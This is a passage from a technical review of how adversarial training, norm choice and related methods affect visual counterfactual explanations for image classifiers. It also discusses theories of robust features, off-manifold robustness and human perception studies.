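The first half is ordinary adversarial training with radius $\epsilon_i$. In the second half, $x$ is an outside image, which for CIFAR-10 comes from a collection of 80 million small pictures. The uniform distribution $u$ gives each of the ten classes 10%. The attack searches within radius $\epsilon_o=1$ of $x$ for the image on which the network's prediction is furthest from $u$, and the weight update then moves that prediction back towards $u$. To make the network confident in "cat", an edit then has to add something that the network did not learn to ignore on unrelated pictures, and this is more likely to be a real feature of cats.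 On the same measurement, RATIO at radius 0.25 scored 84%.

The extra term also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, from 65.0% to 70.5% at the same training radius. Augustin and colleagues think a network trained not to respond to meaningless changes in millions of arbitrary pictures also doesn't respond to them in pictures of dogs and cats.

The benefit is smaller for counterfactuals of ordinary test images. Near CIFAR-10 images, the confidence of RATIO and of the network trained at radius 0.5 falls off similarly, and their edits look about equally good. The difference was clearer on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training and RATIO, both at radius 0.25, had similar robust accuracy (63.0% and 64.8%), but the edits from adversarial training had many artefacts and those from RATIO had few. A third method, which keeps the outside-image term but drops adversarial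 training on the digits, had only 28.8% robust accuracy, yet its edits also looked better than those of the adversarially trained network. If these impressions are right, the edits depend at least as much on what a network learns away from the training data as on its resistance to attack near that data.

### Changing the norm of the edit

On larger images, an $\ell_2$ budget tends to produce changes all over the picture. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, tried other norms from the same family,

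$$\|\delta\|_p=\Bigl(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

with $p=1$, $1.5$ and $2$. A linear approximation shows why $p$ matters. Let $w_i$ be the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to pixel value $i$. An edit $\delta$ then raises the log-probability by about $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and the best edit of a given $\ell_p$ length satisfies

$$|\delta_i|\;\propto\;|w_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

unless a value hits 0 or 1 and has to stop there. For $p=2$ the exponent is 1, so a background value with a tenth of the gradient of a value on the animal's coat changes by a tenth as much. There are a great many background values, and together these small changes are easy to see. For $p=1.5$ the exponent is 2, and the same background value changes by only a hundredth as much. As $p$ approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the edit spends everything on the few values with the largest gradients.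 The pictures match this: $\ell_1$ edits turned scattered single pixels unnatural colours, $\ell_2$ edits altered the background, and $\ell_{1.5}$ edits mostly stayed on the object.

PGD needs a quick way to pull an image back inside the budget after each step, and nobody has an efficient one for $p=1.5$. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the allowed region in the first place. At step $k$ it finds the allowed image $s^k$ that would be best if the classifier were linear, using the formula above, and moves part of the way towards it:

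$$x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma^k)\,x^k+\gamma^k s^k.$$

Any mixture of two allowed images is also allowed, because the region is convex. Auto-Frank-Wolfe starts with a large mixing weight $\gamma^k$, shrinks it over time, and shrinks it further when progress stalls. It runs for 75 steps from five random starts. On $\ell_2$ edits, where both methods work, it reached almost the same target probabilities as Auto-PGD, so the $\ell_{1.5}$ edits probably look different because of the norm, not the optimiser.

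They ran these searches on several ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet: one with standard training, one with $\ell_2$ adversarial training at radius 3, and one with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training at radius 4/255. A fourth was the $\ell_2$-robust network trained for three more epochs against both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which made it more resistant to attacks in several norms. In the pictures, the standard network again reached high confidence without any class features, and the multiple-norm network gave better edits than the plain $\ell_2$ one.

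### Scores and ratings

Boreiko and colleagues computed the FID for 10,000 edits of ImageNet test images, each towards the class that the compared networks together ranked second. They also computed it for images outside the ImageNet distribution, edited towards the class that the networks predicted for them. The second set matters since a method that changed nothing would score very well on the first, because the test images are already real photographs. Lower FIDs in the table are better.

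| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 2 | FID, $\ell_{1.5}$ edits (test / outside) | FID, $\ell_2$ edits (test / outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 0.0% | 9.4 / 50.3 | 20.0 / 60.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 62.4% | 18.3% | 8.3 / 39.3 | 9.1 / 34.9 |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 57.9% | 45.7% | 8.4 / 24.3 | 8.4 / 22.8 |
| $\ell_2$, then multiple norms | 57.5% | 44.6% | 6.9 / 22.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 |

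The scores for outside images clearly separate the standard network from the two with high $\ell_2$ robustness, and the $\ell_\infty$ network lies in between. For $\ell_{1.5}$ edits of test images, the scores barely differ (9.4 against 8.4), presumably because a slightly noisy photograph is still close to a real one. The evidence for the $\ell_{1.5}$ norm is weaker than the evidence for robustness. Averaged over the two sets of images, where lower scores are better, $\ell_{1.5}$ scores 14.8 against 15.5 for $\ell_2$ on the multiple-norm network, but 16.4 against 15.6 on the plain $\ell_2$ network. The $\ell_1$ norm does much worse on both.

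Boreiko and colleagues also asked 18 machine learning researchers to look at edits made to 94 images with the multiple-norm network. The participants said whether each edit was realistic, whether it introduced meaningful features of the target class, and whether the changes were subtle yet understandable.

| Share of "yes" answers | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_{1.5}$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
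| Meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The advantage of $\ell_{1.5}$ over $\ell_2$ was statistically significant for realism ($p=0.02$) and subtlety ($p<0.001$), but there was no real difference in meaningful features. Even with the best norm, participants found meaningful features in under two thirds of cases and called the result realistic in well under half. The study did not include a standard network, so it can't show how much robustness contributed to these rates.

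Higher robust accuracy does not reliably improve FID. In a second comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, the network with the highest $\ell_2$-robust accuracy (81.7%) had an average FID of 34.9 for $\ell_2$ edits, while RATIO, with 79.9%, had 19.1. A network trained only with random noise had 71.4% robust accuracy, but its edits barely changed the image and showed few features of the target class. Boreiko and colleagues also varied the training radius. By eye, 0.1 was too small, the results from 0.25 to 0.75 looked alike, and artefacts returned at 1.0, which fits the earlier doubt about large radii. The average FID stayed between 31.4 and 32.3 from 0.25 upwards, so the artefacts at 1.0 are another visual judgement that the score doesn't reflect.

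*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Its method, DAT, continues training an adversarially trained network with an extra loss that makes it better at modelling images. This loss lowers the energy of real images, as in JEM, and raises the energy of images that PGD has moved towards the data from outside it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, robust accuracy stayed at 39.96% and ordinary accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.3%, while the FID of generated pictures improved from 15.1 to 6.9. A much larger network with only adversarial training had higher robust accuracy (45.9%) than the ResNet-50 but a far worse FID (37.3). These FIDs are for pictures generated from unrelated starting images, not for counterfactuals, but both are produced by the same kind of gradient ascent.

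Yin and colleagues compared counterfactuals from DAT and RATIO at equal confidence. RATIO needed a budget of 8 to reach an average confidence of 0.89 in the target class, and its edits had an FID of 43.2. DAT reached a similar confidence at a budget of 4, with an FID of 25.5. The comparison is fair only if 0.89 means the same for both networks. RATIO's training lowers confidence, and Augustin and colleagues had to correct for this before comparing it with other classifiers, so part of its larger budget may be due to this lower confidence rather than a lack of recognisable features. DAT is generally worse than RATIO at recognising outside images, and it is more overconfident on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

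### Faults that remain in the edits

The spread of $\ell_2$ edits into the background is the only fault that has been measured directly. Boreiko and colleagues took 2,048 ImageNet images with exact object outlines and added up the changes inside and outside each outline. On average, only 57% of an $\ell_2$ edit lay on the object. In one example that turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the $\ell_2$ changes were on average 78 pixels away from the dog, compared with 3 pixels for the $\ell_{1.5}$ edit. Some change outside the outline is reasonable because the new class may need a different shape, but changes that far away have little to do with the breed.

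The edited parts of an image often don't fit with the rest. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, Augustin and colleagues could often identify the edits as synthetic because their features were misaligned. Sometimes several dog heads appeared instead of one dog, or the new animal lay transparently over the original picture. They attribute this to the $\ell_2$ budget, which favors many small changes over a few large ones, so a faint dog across the whole image can use less of the budget than properly repainting one region. The $\ell_{1.5}$ norm reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a random sample of $\ell_{1.5}$ edits, Boreiko and colleagues found a flagpole with a faint crutch painted over it, apparently because the scene had no sensible place for one.

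Yin and colleagues report a related problem in their conference slides. Images that DAT generates from unrelated photographs keep traces of the original background. Starting from pure noise avoids this but raises the FID on CIFAR-10 from 7.6 to 13.7.

Other edits fail because of the classes involved. In the CIFAR-10 edits of every network, a person could see little difference between "car" and "truck", even though the confidence flipped from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-100, edits towards "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man" often produced distorted, uncanny figures. Augustin and colleagues suspect that RATIO makes this worse because it trains the network to have low confidence on a collection of outside images that contains many people. Edits may also fail because the network learned the wrong feature. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse and zebra classifier with $\ell_\infty$ robustness, it seemed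 to associate horses with blue sky, and the translation from zebra to horse failed.

Finally, the budget may be too small for the change. Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a football into a tennis ball, which requires making almost every black or white pixel yellow, and even their largest budget wasn't enough. The classifier's confidence was a useful warning here, since it stayed below 80%, while successful edits typically reach 97% or more. But confidence isn't a reliable check, because Augustin and colleagues found that all their robust networks, including RATIO, sometimes gave extremely high confidence to images in which the new class was barely visible.

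## Why adversarial training makes edits visible

A linear classifier is simple enough to show exactly what adversarial training changes. It predicts one of two classes from the sign of the weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$. If $y=\pm1$ is the true class, the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may change every feature by up to $\epsilon$ can choose each change separately. The most damaging choice is $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon|w_i|$ for every feature, so

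$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;y\bigl(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\bigr)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad\|w\|_1=\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Standard training only increases the first term. Adversarial training also subtracts $\epsilon$ for every unit of weight on any feature. Suppose a feature has the average value $\mu_i y$, with $\mu_i>0$. A positive weight on it adds $w_i\mu_i$ to the average margin and the attack removes $w_i\epsilon$, so the weight lowers the average margin under attack if $\mu_i<\epsilon$. Standard training has no such threshold and will use any number of features that are each barely better than chance.

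Tsipras and colleagues saw this threshold in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation to the digit, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a cut-off set by $\epsilon$. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few of the most correlated pixels resisted attack better than the adversarially trained one. So in the linear case, robustness comes from which features the classifier uses, and adversarial training is one way to select them.

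### One strong feature and many weak ones

The main theoretical example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. It also has many weak features, each normally distributed around a small multiple of $y$. If there are 100 weak features with mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 1, the sign of one weak feature matches $y$ about 62% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign matches $y$ about 99.9% of the time.

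An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.6 moves the mean of every weak feature from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, which reduces the accuracy of the classifier that averages them to about 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, because that feature is $\pm1$ and the attack shifts it by at most 0.6. A classifier that uses only this feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

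A typical member of the positive class has a strong feature of 1 and weak features that average 0.3. We can look for the smallest edit that brings it to each classifier's boundary.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Edit | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 features, by 0.3 each | 0.3 | 3 |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | one feature, by 1 | 1 | 1 |

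The robust classifier's edit is more than three times as large as the other in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but a third as large in the $\ell_2$ norm. It is easier to see because it is concentrated in the strong feature, which moves halfway from one of its two possible values to the other. The other edit shifts 100 weak features by 0.3 each, less than a third of a weak feature's normal spread, so none of the changed values looks unusual.

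The choice of norm also determines which classifier is robust. An $\ell_2$ attack of length 0.6, spread evenly over 100 features, moves each one by 0.06. Under this attack, the average of the weak features is still 99.2% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the strong feature. Adversarial training in the $\ell_2$ norm would therefore keep the weak features. Most of the recognisable image edits came from networks trained in this norm, so the example can't fully explain them.

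Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in their example doesn't depend on the training method or the amount of data. With these numbers, a classifier that misclassifies a fraction $r$ of ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most $19r$ against attacks of size 0.6 or more. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

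Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. An adversarial example has to keep its true class, but a shift of 0.6 gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. After the attack, the odds are more than three million to one that the typical point above belongs to the other class, even though the strong feature still indicates the original class. If only the strong feature is flipped, the odds are equally high that the point still belongs to its original class.

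By the data alone, then, the non-robust classifier's edit changes the class and the robust classifier's does not. The example explains why a robust classifier's edit is easy to see, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the edit is right unless the strong feature defines the class, as an animal's shape arguably does, and the weak features merely accompany it.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the example applies to images. In benchmark image sets, pictures from different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. The accuracy lost in practice would then be a fault of current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues allow for this possibility, but point out that standard networks may rely on brittle features even when a classifier would do just as well without them.

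### Features that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extend the idea to deep networks. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed change:

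$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr]\ge\rho>0,\qquad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In the example above, the worst attack of size 0.6 lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.9 to 0.3 and a weak feature's from 0.3 to −0.3. Standard training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

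To show that image datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they slightly perturbed a picture of a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3% accuracy when they chose the new labels at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In another version, all images of a class received the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would get every dog in the test wrong, yet accuracy was 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that predict the class in ordinary images.

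On this account, a counterfactual search on a standard network changes non-robust features because they give the largest change in output for the smallest change in pixels. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on these features, so the search has to change robust ones instead. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people while the model relies on non-robust features.

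The evidence has several weaknesses. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one relabelling experiment. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one network and no property of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with examples of this kind in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

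Crawford and colleagues also measured how common these bugs are. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also changed the outputs of four others with the same design but different random starts. If it did, the perturbation had presumably changed a feature of the data that all of them had learned. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard network barely affected the others, but at the usual radius of 8/255, only 0.2% did. So at the usual radius, the noise that changes a standard network's prediction consists almost entirely of shared, predictive features, and bugs matter mainly for the smallest edits.

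In the same study, the smallest $\ell_2$ change that altered shared features averaged 0.38 for a standard network and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, these changes are under two brightness steps per value for the standard network and about seven for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also gave some protection against bugs, so it changes the edits in both ways.

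The other half of the theory, the robust features, has a harder problem. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a "robustified" dataset. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the robust network's last layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, its robust accuracy at a radius of 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. But at 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network adversarially trained on the original images. The new network had apparently built non-robust features again from images that were supposed to contain none.

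In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found that robustness from such datasets is limited under stronger attacks. They also doubt that non-robust features deserve to be called features. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images containing either only robust or only non-robust features, using contrastive learning, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. Networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy that natural images give, and those trained on non-robust features kept 43%. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work mainly for supervised learning. This objection matters little when explaining a supervised classifier, because the classifier does use those shortcuts.

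Calling a pattern "non-robust" also doesn't describe what the pattern is. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The theory explains well why noise disappears from the edits. It explains why ears appear instead only if we assume that human vision also ignores small changes to pixels, so that the features that survive adversarial training tend to be ones people can see.

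### The direction of the gradient

A counterfactual search moves the image along the gradient of the classifier's output, so its first steps look like that gradient. Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients as images and found that robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while standard networks' gradients looked like noise. Kaur and colleagues later named such gradients "perceptually aligned" and also found them in classifiers made robust by averaging predictions over random noise. Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust.

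Ilyas and colleagues calculate the gradient for two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The standard classifier's gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the features are uncorrelated, each component of this vector is a feature's mean divided by its variance.

Suppose a broad feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a narrow one has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, since either alone gives 84% accuracy. But dividing each mean by its variance gives the broad feature a weight of 1 and the narrow one a weight of 10. The smallest $\ell_2$ edit from the average positive example barely changes the broad feature, from 1 to 0.98, but moves the narrow one from 0.1 to −0.1. The gradient is 79 degrees away from the line between the class means.

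Adversarial training in the $\ell_2$ norm leaves the mean as it is and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ increases with the training radius. In effect, the classifier treats every feature as more variable than it is, and this makes the most difference to the narrow ones. With $1/\lambda=0.25$, the weights become 0.69 and 0.33, and the angle shrinks to 20 degrees. The edit now lowers the broad feature from 1 to 0.15, which anyone would notice. Accuracy falls from 92% to 85%.

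This calculation shows the same effect for the $\ell_2$ norm that the strong and weak features show for $\ell_\infty$. The robust classifier's edit pushes the narrow feature down to −0.31, two standard deviations beyond the average of the other class. An edit can therefore be clearly visible and point in roughly the right direction but still be implausible, because it ends where real examples are rare. For photographs, the line between class means is the difference between two blurry averages, so alignment with it can't account for details such as a well-placed ear.

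### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, look for the explanation in the data manifold. From any photograph, a few directions lead to other realistic images and all the rest lead to noise. Let $P$ be the projection onto the realistic directions. The share of the gradient that points off the manifold is

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

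They call a model relatively off-manifold robust if noise $u_{\text{off}}$ in the unrealistic directions changes its output little compared with noise $u$ in all directions, that is, if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr)^2}$$

is small. Their first theorem states that the two ratios are equal for very weak normal noise. The proof is short. For a small step, the change in output is $\nabla f\cdot u$, and its average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Keeping only the unrealistic directions leaves $\sigma^2\|\nabla f-P\nabla f\|^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the first ratio.

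The theorem shows that realistic gradients and insensitivity to unrealistic changes are the same property, but it doesn't explain why robust networks have it. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, so one might expect it to reduce sensitivity to realistic and unrealistic changes equally.

Srinivas and colleagues' answer is easiest to follow for a related method, which adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss. Since the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the objective splits:

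$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2.$$

The classifier needs sensitivity along the manifold to separate dogs from cats, so reducing that sensitivity raises the classification loss. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity does not raise this loss, because no training image lies off the manifold. Training therefore removes off-manifold sensitivity first. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument rather than a proof, since it assumes that a network can adjust the two kinds of sensitivity independently.

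Their second theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class for every image. If a cat is equally likely to appear on any background, changing the background doesn't change this classifier's output, so its gradient is zero there. The gradient is nonzero only in the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, which the paper calls the signal. The theorem guarantees little when every part of the image carries some information about the class, which Srinivas and colleagues say can happen with large and varied sets of classes.

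To test this account, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using several regularisation methods at many strengths. They estimated the realistic directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, then added random noise either along those directions (realistic noise) or at right angles to them (unrealistic noise). Networks with little or no regularisation were more sensitive to the unrealistic noise. As regularisation increased, this sensitivity fell while sensitivity to realistic noise stayed about the same. With still more regularisation, sensitivity to realistic noise also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

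They also compared each network's gradient with the score $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, the direction that makes an image more typical of its class, as estimated by a diffusion model. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The same pattern appeared with each training method, which is good evidence that the cause isn't specific to adversarial training. Both measurements depend on other networks, though, because the autoencoder determines which directions count as realistic and another image network is used to measure the similarity.

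This account explains better than the others why edits should look realistic as well as visible. But the theorem applies only to tiny steps from a real photograph, while a search with a budget of 3 takes hundreds of steps and soon moves away from real photographs. The account therefore covers the whole search only if the gradient stays realistic at every step. A realistic edit also doesn't have to change the true class, because a classifier can still misclassify images on the manifold, like the one that calls a dog with a lighter coat a cat.

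### The classifier as an energy-based model

If gradients of robust classifiers resemble scores, perhaps the classifiers have learned something about the distribution of images. The energy defined for JEM makes this precise. One reads $\exp(f(x)[y])$ as proportional to the joint probability of image $x$ and label $y$. A step that raises the probability of the target class $t$ then has the direction

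$$\nabla_x\log\hat p_t(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid t)-\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

An edit toward the class "cat" makes the image more typical of cats and less typical of images in general. Anything that cat images share with other images, such as a lawn, affects both and cancels out, which agrees with the second theorem of Srinivas and colleagues.

One can read any classifier this way, even a standard one, but for most the reading will be wrong. Adding the same arbitrary function of $x$ to every output changes the energy completely but not the class probabilities. The usual loss depends only on these probabilities in both standard and adversarial training, so neither forces the energy to describe real images. Srinivas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the energy of robust classifiers comes closer to doing so, and they believe they were the first to compare such gradients with independent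 estimates of the score.

On this reading, a classifier with a better implicit model of images should produce better edits, even at the same robust accuracy. DAT fits this, since it greatly improved generated images at the same robust accuracy. JEM fits less well because it was trained explicitly as an energy-based model, yet its edits were very noisy. Either its energy described images poorly, or a good description is not enough to produce good edits.

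### How much of input space counts as "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues consider all of input space instead of the neighbourhood of a photograph. For each class, they study the set of all images to which a network gives that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and raise the class probability by gradient ascent until it passes 90%. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples,

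$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

For real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, the ratio is about 10. For a standard network's samples, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the network confidently classifies as cats images that vary in nearly every possible way. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but the most robust ones still had a ratio of about 250. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

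The proposed link with adversarial examples is that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog is near an image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid, each direction in which it does not extend adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. The measured distances followed the same trend. The squared $\ell_2$ distance from random noise was about 600 for the networks with the lowest ratios and close to zero for those with the highest. Distances from real photographs were only slightly shorter.

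Counterfactual edits should therefore become longer and more recognisable as the ratio falls. One of the most robust networks, with 71% robust accuracy, produced recognisable samples for the horse, dog and deer classes, which had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and all its samples looked like noise. A network that fails this test may still give recognisable edits of real images, because noise is a much harder starting point than a photograph and the search stops as soon as it reaches 90%.

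The ratio depends on the distance more than it seems to. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and if the search hardly has to move, the samples keep that variation. A ratio near 3,060 may therefore mean little more than that almost every noise image is close to an image the network classifies as "cat". The fixed threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence on images they classify correctly, so requiring 90% selects a more extreme set of images for them than for a standard network.

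Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain their result, since robust networks shrink the whole region instead of just ignoring certain features. The linear example supports part of this objection. A classifier that ignores the 100 weak features accepts any values for them, so its region is half of the space, as is the region of the classifier that averages them. But the example also counts against dimension as a general explanation, because the two classifiers have regions of the same dimension but very different robustness.

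### When the training radius is too large

All of these accounts require a training radius large enough to suppress the brittle directions, but they differ on what happens beyond that point. In the example with one strong feature, any radius between 0.3 and 0.9 makes the weak features useless and leaves the strong one useful. At a radius of 1, the attack can push the strong feature to zero in both classes. Nothing then separates the classes, so the resulting classifier's edits would show nothing about either one.

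Images have many features of different strengths, so the theory of robust and non-robust features predicts that edits will gradually lose detail as the training radius grows, with fine details going first, then larger shapes and colours. The training labels also become wrong once the attack can change an image's true class, which is why Augustin and colleagues doubted the value of large radii. Tsipras and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 pictures with an $\ell_2$ limit of 4.7, fifteen times the training radius of 0.314, and note that training against such large changes would be impossible for the same reason. In a separate set of networks, accuracy fell from 92.2% without adversarial training to 88.4% at a training radius of about 0.31 and 75.8% at about 1.25.

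The model with two normal distributions predicts no such decline in the edits. As the radius grows, the gradient turns steadily towards the line joining the class means, and only accuracy falls. But the formula holds only up to some maximum radius, and the model has no fine detail that could be lost.

The most specific prediction, from off-manifold robustness, is that edits should get worse once training begins to suppress sensitivity to realistic changes. By then there is little sensitivity to unrealistic changes left to remove, so its share of the gradient can rise again and bring artefacts back into the edits. The search also has to change the image more to reach the same confidence. Srinivas and colleagues observed the corresponding decline in gradient alignment on CIFAR-10 and a 64-by-64 version of ImageNet. They propose that the limit is the sensitivity of the best possible classifier,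 since a less sensitive network must be ignoring real differences between classes.

Boreiko and colleagues saw artefacts return at their largest radius, which fits this pattern, though they judged the artefacts only by eye. The energy-based reading ties the edits to how well the network models images, so it sets no limit on the radius. The dimension account predicts better edits as long as the participation ratio keeps falling. Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks that differed in design, data and training method, so their results can't show whether the ratio keeps falling once the gradients start to deteriorate. Measuring the ratio and the quality of the gradients across networks that differ only in radius would show whether it does.

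## Whether people see the target class in the edit

Most of the evidence so far that an edit adds cat ears or zebra stripes comes from people who knew the target class. Researchers described their own pictures, and the raters in Boreiko and colleagues' study judged whether features of a named class had appeared. Someone who knows the target is "cat" may see a cat in a few ambiguous marks. A stricter test is to show the edited photograph to people who don't know the target and ask them what they see.

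### Category choices after an edit

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran this test with 119 people recruited online. They took photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and used PGD to edit each photograph towards each of the other eight categories. They generated the edits with four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained at $\ell_2$ radii of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then pressed one of nine labelled buttons. Random guessing would pick the target category about 11% of the time.

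Participants chose the target category 60% of the time when the edits came from the network trained at radius 3 and had a budget of 30. Edits of the same size from the standard network did not move their choices towards the target. Gaziv and colleagues also blended photographs with real pictures of the target category, scaled down to the same budget, and this had no effect either. The size of the change therefore can't explain the result.

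A budget of 30 is ten times the training radius. Spread evenly, it would change every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, so these edits are not subtle. But two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people still recognise objects reliably under random noise of size 30.

A second experiment used edits that pushed the image away from its original category without targeting another. At the same budget, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. It seems easier to stop a photograph from looking like a dog than to make it look like a specific other animal.

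Edits from the network trained at radius 1 had much less effect on people than edits from the networks trained at radii 3 and 10. Those two networks were about equally good at steering people towards a target, but the one trained at 10 needed larger edits to disrupt the original category. This is consistent with an intermediate radius working best, although three radii are too few to say where the best one lies. Edits from $\ell_\infty$-trained networks also steered people significantly less than edits from $\ell_2$-trained ones.

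The starting photograph mattered less. The target rate was 51% for pictures of the same nine categories from other sources and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet. It reached 70% when the search started from random noise, though for some categories the search often produced nothing convincing.

### What a forced choice can show

Participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study had to press one of the nine buttons even if they saw nothing they could name, so someone who saw a green smear may well have pressed "frog".

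Researchers had already argued about this problem in connection with adversarial images made to fool ordinary networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate how a machine would label such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak, depended on which answers the experimenters offered, and fell nearly to chance when the choice of images and answers was controlled. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

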